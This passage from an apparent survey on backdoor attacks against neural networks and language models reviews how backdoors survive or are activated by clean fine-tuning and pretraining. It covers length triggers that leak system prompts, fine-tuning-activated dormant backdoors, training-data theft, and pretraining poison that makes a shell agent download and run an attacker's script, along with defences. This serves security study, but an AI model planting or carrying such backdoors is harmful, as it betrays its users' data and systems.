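BAD-BOOM, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, gives sensitive weights a larger share of the shift. It estimates sensitivity with Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. The limit on the shift then changes from a sphere to an ellipsoid, which one can write as

Σᵢ (εᵢ/sᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

where sᵢ is larger for more sensitive weights. In the example, setting sᵢ to 10 for the 100 sensitive weights and 1 for the others would put about 95% of the shift's length in the sensitive weights. Training then has to keep the backdoor loss low under large changes to exactly those weights.

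Zhao and colleagues compared BAD-BOOM with ordinary training and SAM on three small language models. The trigger was a fixed phrase, a single word or a topic of conversation, and the target behaviour was an insult or a refusal. The clean trainer then used SFT to teach sentiment analysis, mathematics or instruction following. Zhao and colleagues report that BAD-BOOM consistently kept a high ASR across these settings, and that its models performed competitively on ordinary tasks.

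These tests are more varied than those of sequential backdoor learning, since the clean trainer teaches the model something new. However, the models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, the clean training consisted only of SFT, and the target behaviours are short fixed responses, like the refusal in the P-Trojan experiments. BAD-BOOM can widen the basin only in the directions that its sensitivity estimate identifies. Chen and colleagues found that the worst directions stay sharp even as models grow, so clean training that followed one of them could still remove the backdoor.

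### Triggers unlike the clean data

A poisoner can also choose a trigger that makes the model process triggered inputs less like ordinary ones, so less of what it learns from clean data carries over to them.

*Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) studies a case where this similarity is a serious problem for the attacker. The backdoor makes a chat model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. The clean trainer applies "re-alignment", further training on harmful requests paired with refusals. Apart from the missing trigger, these requests are almost the same as the inputs that set off the backdoor.

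Cao and colleagues first removed refusals from two Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo without a trigger. The models then complied with 80% to 100% of harmful test requests. Re-alignment with only 20 refusal examples, plus 400 harmless conversations for the Llama models, cut compliance to 6% or less. A backdoor with a short trigger could reach an ASR above 90% in all three models before re-alignment. Promptfoo's *Backdoor Persistent LLM Unalignment* (2023), an entry in a database of language-model vulnerabilities, says that retraining easily removes such short triggers and that Cao and colleagues' attack uses longer ones.

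Cao and colleagues link persistence to how much the trigger changes the model's internal activity. A short trigger at the end of a harmful request probably changes it very little, so a model that learns to refuse the plain request will also refuse the triggered one. A long trigger makes up much more of the input and should change the activity more. Cao and colleagues report strong persistence against re-alignment, but they re-aligned the model with only 20 refusals and a few hundred conversations, far less clean training than most models in this field receive.

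*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, so an attacker need not add any particular word. Language models must represent word order, and the positional information they use for this also reveals how long the text is. The backdoor can respond to inputs above a certain length, within a range of lengths or at one exact length.

To find out what triggers the backdoor, Wen and colleagues took inputs well below the threshold and changed only their position numbers. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect. Doubling the distance between neighbouring positions raised the share of inputs given the target label from 24.2%, roughly its natural frequency, to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the share to 100%. Adding padding that the model ignored also had no effect. The backdoor therefore responds to the distances between the words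 the model attends to, not the physical length of the input.

They also tested how well a simple classifier could tell long inputs from short ones using each layer's representation. In a clean model, this became harder towards the last layer, as the representations came to reflect mainly the topic of the text. In the backdoored model, it remained perfectly possible at every layer, because poisoning had taught the model to carry information about length all the way to its output.

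Wen and colleagues tested persistence with a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. They planted the backdoor with programming examples, and the model leaked the correct prompt every time once inputs were a few words past the threshold. After they fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the ASR fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without a backdoor, so normal performance checks would not have revealed the backdoor.

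An ASR of 40% is more impressive here than it would be for a classifier, because a model without the backdoor would hardly ever respond to a news article with its system prompt. The clean data may also have contradicted the backdoor. The same news dataset contains articles well above the threshold, and any of these in the clean data would have taught the model to respond normally to the trigger. This almost never happens with rare-word triggers, because clean data seldom contains them.

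A related experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that such contradictions can weaken a backdoor. When they added 100 correctly labelled examples of the trigger length to the poisoned training data, the ASR of a backdoor that required one exact length fell to 78%, while a backdoor that responded to every length above a threshold still reached 95%. Clean examples can contradict a threshold trigger only at their own lengths, and the model may treat them as exceptions.

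### What breaks each attack

| Attack | What it needs from the clean trainer | What weakens or removes the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | Frozen early layers and a task that includes the target class | Fine-tuning all layers |
| Layerwise poisoning | Small changes to the lower layers and a similar task | A higher learning rate |
| NeuBA | Training that preserves the trigger's representation | Full fine-tuning in image networks, and some tasks in BERT |
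| Sequential backdoor learning | Further training on similar data | Larger changes to the weights, as on ImageNet-10 |
| BAD-BOOM | Changes that stay inside the widened region | Changes that leave that region |
| Long triggers | Training that affects plain requests more than triggered ones | Clean data that the model processes like triggered requests |
| MetaBackdoor | Little clean data that contradicts the length rule | Unrelated fine-tuning, though only partly |

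Full fine-tuning completely defeats the latent backdoor, which depends on the early layers staying fixed. Usually, though, backdoors weaken gradually as fine-tuning changes the weights more. Layerwise poisoning, for example, weakened as the learning rate rose, with no sharp threshold between success and failure.

A change of task can harm a backdoor in two ways. The model has more to learn, so the clean gradients are larger and the weights move further. In a classifier, the new task may also remove the target label. A network retrained to recognize street signs can no longer label a picture "cat", even if it still detects the trigger. Language models keep the same vocabulary across tasks, so a model fine-tuned to sort news articles can still produce a refusal or leak a system prompt.

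The figures for different attacks are therefore weak evidence of which one is more persistent. Sequential backdoor learning kept an ASR of 100% when the clean trainer used more images from the same dataset. MetaBackdoor kept about 40% in a harder test, a change from programming to news.

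## Backdoors that clean fine-tuning activates or strengthens

The attacks described so far are designed to keep a backdoor working despite clean fine-tuning, but others depend on it. In these attacks, the released model behaves normally even when the trigger is present, until the user's training on harmless data activates the target behaviour.

Clean fine-tuning can activate or strengthen a backdoor because a small training step on clean data lowers the backdoor loss when the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses have a positive dot product. A poisoner can therefore release a model whose backdoor loss is too high for the trigger to work, and rely on the user's clean fine-tuning to lower it. Hibernated Backdoor, a 2022 attack, uses this idea. Li and colleagues explain in *Dormant Backdoor* that the attack aligns the gradients of clean and triggered examples, so training on clean data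 also moves the model towards a backdoored state.

A test at release misses such a backdoor even if the tester knows the trigger, because the trigger does not work yet. Experiments must measure the trigger's effect both before and after clean fine-tuning to show that the training activated the backdoor. They also need an unpoisoned control, because harmless fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even without poisoning. Other changes to a model can also activate a dormant backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes one that becomes active when the model's owner removes certain training data at the attacker's request.

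### Simulating the user's training

RIPPLe accounts for only one step of clean fine-tuning. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAB, a method that simulates more of them. FAB repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on general-purpose instructions, measures how strongly the copy shows the unwanted behaviour, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will show it more strongly. Another part of the loss keeps the original model's answers close to those of a harmless model. FAB also trains the model to show the behaviour when its weights are randomly changed, to cover fine-tuning runs that differ from the simulation.

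In the main experiments, the behaviour appears in response to ordinary prompts once the user has fine-tuned the model. FAB therefore resembles a backdoor, except that fine-tuning, rather than a trigger in the prompt, activates the behaviour.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested three behaviours: mentioning a brand name, complying with harmful requests, and refusing ordinary ones. The table shows how often each appeared, with the rate for an unpoisoned model in brackets.

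| Behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0.0%) | 27.5% (0.0%) | 48.3% (0.0%) |
| Brand name, Phi-2 | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.6% (0.0%) | 47.2% (0.0%) | 65.3% (0.0%) | 43.8% (0.0%) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 3.2-1B | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
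| Harmful compliance, Llama 3.2-3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
| Refusal, Llama 3.2-1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | Not tested |
| Refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | Not tested |

Fine-tuning on programming data alone raised harmful compliance from 4.4% to 42.7% in the unpoisoned version of the larger Llama model, so the poisoning accounts for only about half of the poisoned model's 89.9%.

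Fine-tuning on general instructions did not make the model mention the brand name or refuse requests. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that this fine-tuning directly trains the model to give normal answers. Another reason may be that FAB had simulated fine-tuning on this same kind of data. When they simulated fine-tuning on other datasets, the attack was each time least effective against users who fine-tuned on the same dataset as the simulation. This is surprising because FAB optimizes for that case. But the simulated runs were much shorter than the users' runs, and the longer training may have overwritten the behavior that the first steps activated.

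### How much the user's settings matter

Gloaguen and colleagues' tests of the brand name in Llama 3.2-1B do not support their general claim that FAB is robust to the user's choices. The table shows averages over five runs.

| User's fine-tuning | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
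| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| One fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Low-rank adapter | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| SGD optimizer | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The default optimizer was AdamW, a variant of Adam. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes much smaller steps at the same learning rate, so it may hardly have changed the model. The behaviour also nearly vanished at higher and lower learning rates. Activation therefore seems to require a weight change large enough to bring out the behaviour but too small to erase it.

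An unreliable attack can still be worthwhile for the poisoner, because many people may fine-tune the same released model and the attack only needs to succeed with some of them. The attack also carried over to preference training with DPO, which the poisoner had not simulated. After that training, the brand name appeared in 12% of answers.

Cruder changes to the weights brought out the behaviour more reliably than fine-tuning did. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory, raised the rate of the behaviour from 0.3% to 91.8%. Adding enough random noise raised it to 99.1%. This suggests that the released model occupies a small harmless region of weight space, and that many large enough changes move it outside that region. Users can therefore check for the behaviour by testing a 4-bit or noisy copy before fine-tuning.

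Such a test would be harder to apply to a version of FAB that also needs a keyword in the prompt, because the tester would presumably have to know the keyword. Needing a keyword makes this version a true backdoor. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned the brand in 0.1% of answers when the keyword was present. After fine-tuning, it mentioned the brand in 40% to 68% of answers with the keyword, depending on the user's dataset, and in at most 0.4% without it.

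FAB also made the released models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model trained for harmful compliance solved 56.4% of the mathematics problems on one test, compared with 68.5% for the original. But a poisoner can still attract users by making the model better at something they want. Gloaguen and colleagues built a FAB model that beat its unpoisoned counterpart by six points on a test of Galician, a language that most models handle poorly.

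### Dormant backdoors in vision models

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li and colleagues simulated the user's fine-tuning in a similar way, but their backdoor had a trigger, a faint pattern added to an image. They attacked CLIP, a model that links images and text, and poisoned it using only ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The user then trained a low-rank adapter on one of five other datasets, with 16 images per class.

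Before the user's training, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.1% and 0.6%. Afterwards it was above 99% on all five datasets. The BadNets backdoor's ASR fell from over 90% to between 4% and 64%. Clean accuracy stayed within two points of an unpoisoned model's.

The attack also depended much less on the user's settings than FAB did. Its ASR was at least 94% after every fine-tuning method tried, including 96.5% after full fine-tuning. It was 100% with SGD and 95.7% at ten times the default learning rate. However, these tests were easier for the poisoner, who had images from the same dataset as the user, but of different classes.

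The attack by Li and colleagues relies on common concepts, such as "dog", having similar internal representations across datasets, so the poisoner needs a target that will exist among the user's classes. This qualifies their claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the user's task. In the experiments, the target was the first class of each dataset, and a poisoner who knew nothing about the task could not have known which class that was. The user's training was also fairly light, with only 16 images per class.

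The released model passed all seven defences that Li and colleagues tried, while BadNets failed every one. They explain that these defences look for a backdoor that is already active. This explanation would no longer apply if the defences were run after the user's training, when the backdoor is active.

### Poison-then-Hide

*Poison-then-Hide*, by Jin and colleagues, describes a more demanding attack. In their main experiments, the user fine-tunes the whole network, and the poisoner has a small dataset for the same kind of task but none of the user's images. The poisoner first searches for a trigger that works across several simulated fine-tuned models, then trains the network on the user's kind of task and the backdoor together. A final round of training hides the backdoor before release.

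The experiments cover six image datasets, with five random seeds for each result. The four rival attacks were Hibernated Backdoor, an adaptation of FAB to image networks, the latent attack and the neuron-level attack. The last two mostly failed under full fine-tuning. The table shows the ASR before and after the user's training for the three strongest attacks, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), aerial photographs (RESISC) and lymph-node images (Camelyon17).

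| Network and user's data | Poison-then-Hide | Hibernated Backdoor | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, house numbers | 7.2% → 54.1% | 11.7% → 53.8% | 99.9% → 52.3% |
| ResNet50, aerial photographs | 0.0% → 87.1% | 7.0% → 12.3% | 97.3% → 22.4% |
| CLIP, aerial photographs | 6.1% → 60.4% | 2.1% → 2.1% | 100% → 2.0% |
| ResNet50, lymph nodes | 57.6% → 97.8% | 83.3% → 97.3% | 63.3% → 97.4% |
| CLIP, lymph nodes | 12.9% → 73.3% | 54.7% → 53.1% | 100% → 59.9% |

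Poison-then-Hide was far ahead on aerial photographs. On house numbers, and on lymph nodes with ResNet50, the three attacks were within two points of each other, well inside the margin of error. Hibernated Backdoor also went from dormant to active under full fine-tuning on house numbers, so Poison-then-Hide is not the only attack that can do this. The comparison with FAB is of limited value because the adapted version was usually active at release, and so lacked the dormancy that defines the original.

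The near-zero ASR at release on aerial photographs is also weak evidence that the backdoor was inactive. The released ResNet50 labelled only 2% of clean aerial photographs correctly, about the rate expected from random guessing among 45 classes. A backdoor is unlikely to show up in how a network classifies these images if the network cannot yet classify them.

Jin and colleagues also tested a user who trains a low-rank adapter on house numbers. The ASR was 55%, but this was a single run. The backdoor also survived when the user had about 200 times as much data as the poisoner, again with an ASR of 55%.

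### When the user's data looks different

In a harder test, the poisoner used RESISC and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, another collection of aerial photographs. Both contain the target class, "parking lot". For lymph nodes, the user trained on images from three hospitals and tested on a fourth. The table gives Flip-ASR, which counts only images that the trigger itself moves into the target class.

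| Network | User's data | Poison-then-Hide | Best rival with a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | UC Merced | 87.5% | 17.9% (FAB) |
| CLIP | UC Merced | 48.9% | 0.6% (latent backdoor) |
| DINOv2 | UC Merced | 39.7% | 5.3% (FAB) |
| ResNet50 | Lymph nodes, new hospital | 71.8% | 63.3% (Hibernated Backdoor) |
| DINOv2 | Lymph nodes, new hospital | 40.5% | 23.2% (FAB) |

Poison-then-Hide led by 17 points with CLIP on the lymph-node images. Its advantage is clear for all three networks on UC Merced but less certain on lymph nodes. In a separate comparison of ordinary attack success rate over ten pairs of runs, it beat the closest rival by only 3.6 points with ResNet50, and its 6.8-point lead with CLIP was not statistically significant.

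The attack failed when the user's images differed more from the poisoner's. The poisoner prepared the backdoor on images of house numbers, and the user fine-tuned on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both datasets have the same ten classes, yet the Flip-ASR was only 0.04%. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on the user's task.

Jin and colleagues also took networks in which fine-tuning on house numbers had already activated the backdoor and tested them on handwritten digits. The Flip-ASR fell from 45% to 1%. The trigger therefore did not work on handwritten digits even when the backdoor was active, so the user's training does not fully explain the earlier failure. The poisoner has to anticipate the kind of task, the target class and roughly what the images will look like. Jin and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim the attack transfers to arbitrary tasks.

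### Learning the user's task with the backdoor

According to Jin and colleagues, the attack succeeds largely because the network learns the user's kind of task alongside the backdoor. When they poisoned a network on aerial photographs, the ASR passed 90% while clean accuracy was still around 20%. They saved copies of the network at different levels of clean accuracy and fine-tuned each one. Copies with higher clean accuracy before fine-tuning tended to have a higher ASR afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54.

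They suggest that joint training makes the backdoor depend on the same internal features as the ordinary task, and that clean fine-tuning preserves these features because it relies on them. But the more accurate copies had presumably also trained on the backdoor for longer. Longer training could make the backdoor stronger and more persistent without visibly raising the ASR at release, as in Zhan and colleagues' agents.

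Hibernated Backdoor reports a network that reached 68% accuracy on aerial photographs before release but had an attack success rate of only 12% after fine-tuning, so learning the task did not ensure that the backdoor would work. The choice of trigger also matters. When Jin and colleagues planted backdoors with three other triggers, fine-tuning largely erased the backdoors.

Jin and colleagues say they have not established why clean fine-tuning brings a concealed backdoor back. Concealment cut the ResNet50's accuracy on aerial photographs from 92% to 2%, and the user's training restored it to 93%. One possible explanation is that the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task, so relearning that task restores both.

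### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested most of the defences on ResNet50 with aerial photographs, where the ASR after fine-tuning was 87%.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class | Flagged none of five released models and one of five fine-tuned models, but with the wrong target class |
| DECREE | Tries to reconstruct a trigger from the encoder | Flagged no models |
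| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images | Cut the ASR to 20% but accuracy to 62% |
| MIMIC | Trains the network to imitate a clean reference | Cut the ASR to below 4%, but it rose again after more clean training |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and trains against them | ASR stayed near 100%, then 82% after more clean training |
| DeDe | Filters out suspicious inputs | Rejected 79% of clean inputs, or 89% with CLIP |
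| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs the trigger in CLIP models and repairs them | Flagged all five models and cut the ASR to 2%, with 95% accuracy |

A defender would normally try to recover the accuracy lost to Fine-Pruning with more clean training. The extra training restored accuracy to 92% but also raised the attack success rate from 20% to 48%. A low attack success rate right after a repair is therefore poor evidence that the repair will last.

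MIMIC's result depended on the reference network. When it repaired a fine-tuned model using a clean reference, the attack success rate (ASR) was only 7% after further training. With a pruned copy of the suspect network as the reference, the ASR returned to 25%. Repairing the released model instead led to higher ASRs after the user's training, at 20% with the clean reference and 47% with the pruned copy. CLIP-Inspector was the only clear success, but it works only on CLIP models.

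### Stealing the clean trainer's data

Clean fine-tuning can also give a backdoor new data to leak. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues plant a backdoor that makes a model repeat queries from its training data. The poisoner uses their own data to train the model to do this when it receives a special instruction, which serves as the trigger. A company then fine-tunes the model on private examples and offers it to the public. When the poisoner sends the instruction, the model returns queries from the company's private examples.

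At this stage, the poisoner only needs to send prompts and read the answers, which requires no access to the weights. The queries can be the most valuable part of a dataset, because a competitor who has them can often get good answers from another model.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples. In the most successful realistic test, they asked for queries beginning with particular common words, taken from public datasets, and recovered 76.3% of the fine-tuning queries word for word. When they knew all the real opening words and how many queries began with each, and could sample as often as they liked, they recovered 94.9% from the largest model.

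This attack works because the fine-tuning loss can cover the query in each example as well as the answer. The model then learns to predict the queries as well as answer them, and after several passes over the data it may memorize many queries. According to Zhang and colleagues, several popular training frameworks include the query in the loss by default. The backdoor only has to connect the poisoner's instruction to whatever queries the model has most recently memorized, so it doesn't need to store any private data itself.

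More clean training therefore makes the theft easier. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the model's outputs r matched real queries x with

match ratio = 2|p| ÷ (|x| + |r|)

where p is the part that the two texts share from the beginning, and the bars denote length. A perfect copy scores 100%. The ratio generally rose with each pass through the private data and levelled off after seven or eight. For most backdoors, further training on the same data adds little or weakens the connection between trigger and target behaviour. Here it improves the model's memory of exactly what the poisoner wants.

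Leaving the queries out of the loss removes most of the threat. In Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the average match ratio from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% scored by a model without the backdoor that was trained with the queries in the loss. The clean trainer can make this change without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues' other measures were less useful. Training only a low-rank adapter or storing the fine-tuned model at 8-bit precision made little difference. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example by adding noise during training, cut the match ratio from 51% to about 1% in a test with mathematics problems. But it also reduced the share of problems the model solved from 14% to less than 5%.

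## Poisoned pretraining data followed by clean post-training

Most of the attacks described so far require the poisoner to train the model before someone else fine-tunes it. A weaker poisoner can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining. The developer then trains a model from scratch on a huge amount of web text that includes a few poisoned documents, and all later training is clean. This attack can also reach developers who never download anyone else's model.

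### What this poisoner cannot do

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assume a poisoner who can write a small share of the pretraining documents. The poisoner does not choose where these documents fall in the training order, does not know the model's architecture, and has no influence over post-training.

These limits rule out most of the earlier techniques. RIPPLe, layerwise poisoning and BAD-BOOM all change the training loss, and FAB needs the actual weights to simulate fine-tuning. A poisoner who only supplies documents also cannot test the backdoor and keep training if it is weak, even though strength at release made a large difference in Zhan and colleagues' agents. In the P-Trojan experiments, 40% of the poisoned training data contained the trigger, compared with 0.1% or less here. Clean training also starts long before post-training,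 because nearly everything the model trains on after each poisoned document is clean.

The poisoner also does not know the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Poison written as a conversation will therefore be formatted differently from the conversations the model has after release.

An attacker first has to get the poisoned documents into the corpus. Zhang and colleagues consider a share of 0.1% realistic. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia before a snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for the open model OLMo, so this would poison nearly 0.3% of that data. However, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the more recent Dolma 3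 corpus, so altering 6.5% of it would affect about 0.004% of documents.

Graf and colleagues looked instead at public comments on web pages, which they found on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, text extraction kept 72% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance that a comment attempted on a random page ends up in the training data, so a poisoner who wanted 250 documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The true number could be higher, because the estimate counts every page with comments as open to the poisoner, and many sites moderate comments or require a login. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3, but a poisoner would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13% of documents, and each success would add only a short comment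 to a longer page.

### Four attacks on chat models

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents, written as conversations in the chat templates of five other models, made up 0.1% of the tokens. None of these templates matched the one used later. The models then went through clean SFT for helpfulness and safety, followed by preference training with DPO. Each model had one of four target behaviours.

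| Target behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Larger models leaked more than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written extraction attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable difference from unpoisoned models |
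| Preferring one product, or asserting a false comparison | No | Consistent bias towards the poisoner's choice |

Three of the four attacks survived, meaning they had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a lower bar than keeping a high ASR. Most of the behaviours are hard to measure in a model that has not yet learned to chat, so Zhang and colleagues give examples rather than measurements for the models before post-training. The results therefore show only what was left of each attack after clean training, not how much that training removed. The attack on product and fact comparisons has no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor.

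The harmful-request backdoor probably failed because safety training covers almost the same inputs. The poisoned requests and the developer's safety examples came from the same public dataset, so refusals of plain requests could carry over to triggered ones. Cao and colleagues had the same problem with short triggers. The trigger still often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent, which did not happen in unpoisoned models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining data, may have been too weak to give a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, a more capable model might keep this backdoor, as models did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, where the poisoner trained the weights directly.

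Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. The attack still clearly worked after post-training when 0.001% of the pretraining data, or one million tokens, was poisoned.

### The number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text and 0.1% of a larger corpus is more poison. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

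The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This drop in the poisoned share, by a factor of more than 20, had little effect on the result.

This fits the earlier point that clean data almost never contains the trigger and so does little to correct the response to it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any forgetting caused by the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together in their main comparison, so it cannot separate these two effects. But they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered most. They found the same when they fine-tuned an existing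 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These experiments show how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also tested how long a backdoor lasts, with mixed results. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. In one run the backdoor weakened faster than in another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so the early decline didn't reliably predict how much of the backdoor would remain.

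In a related run, the poisoned model at first also tended to switch language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining soon stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded gradually. For a while, clean training therefore made the backdoor harder to find by accident without removing it.

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of a fine-tuning run, the harmless examples that followed eventually brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. They also simulated safety training for the language-switching backdoor by training models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut the ASR to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, these examples directly discourage the target behaviour, answering in German, which ordinary post-training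 would seldom do. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### From poisoned text to a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a complete pipeline for building an agent. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The target behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the memorized command could do many things.

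All the post-training was clean. SFT used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal tasks and the rest general instructions and safe answers to harmful requests. DPO followed, using about 9,400 pairs of answers, one safer than the other. Finally, the models went through RL on 200 shell tasks that a program could check.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One is a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other is any file path that contains a certain company's name. Such paths appear in everyday requests on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model is released.

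The table shows results for poisoned documents that stated the backdoor rule in prose, the more effective of two designs. Each figure is an average over three trained copies. The first four columns of results give Pass@32 (at least one success in 32 attempts).

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
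| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The ordinary string was more effective at every size, and its lead grew with the size of the model.

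The figures barely changed during DPO and RL, but both stages were short. According to the published settings, SFT took roughly 11,000 steps, while DPO took about 220 with a peak learning rate one fortieth as high, and RL used only about 60 batches of tasks. Nearly all the clean training therefore happened during SFT, so these results are weak evidence that the backdoor would survive a long RL stage.

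### Why the backdoor appears after SFT

The ASR usually rose during SFT, whereas it fell in agents whose weights the attacker had trained. In one set of tests by Zhan and colleagues, clean SFT cut the ASR of such agents from 100% to between 40% and 49%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat template. After pretraining, a model can continue a document but has not learned to read a request in this format and answer with a command, so it also scores about zero on ordinary shell tasks. SFT teaches the format, and the association between trigger and command can then show up in the model's answers. Unlike in FAB or Poison-then-Hide, the poisoner did not have to hide the backdoor, because the pretrained model cannot yet do the task used to test for it.

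The figures after pretraining are therefore not a useful baseline. SFT could have weakened the association considerably while also teaching the model to act on it, and the ASR would measure only the combined effect. Separating the two would require testing the association in a form the pretrained model can handle, such as completing a sentence about the trigger.

The format explanation also does not fit every model. For the ordinary string at 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, but the rate was 85.0% in one copy and only about 1% and 4% in the other two. The first copy had evidently learned to produce the command in an unfamiliar format without any SFT, and it is unclear why.

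### What the controls cover

Since the unpoisoned control models never produced the command, the poison must have caused it. The poisoned models did about as well as the controls on ordinary work. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the controls. After RL, they began with the correct command on 67.2% of ordinary shell tasks, compared with 64.6% for the controls.

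The ordinary-string backdoor did not depend on memorized paths. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents.

For the rare string, Hu and colleagues repeated the prompts with a harmless identifier in its place, but they report no matching test for the company path, with another company's path in the ordinary setup requests. The models with the company-path backdoor produced no false alarms on 300 ordinary shell tasks, but those were different requests. Part of the 92.7% could therefore be a response to the kind of request rather than the company's name. If so, the backdoor would also affect users outside the targeted company, which would make it more harmful but easier to notice.

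The test was also harder for the rare trigger than for the ordinary one. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a plausible answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as finding files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that involved downloading or installing, so the backdoor had to override a clear request for something else. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% therefore reflects the requests as well as the triggers.

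### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

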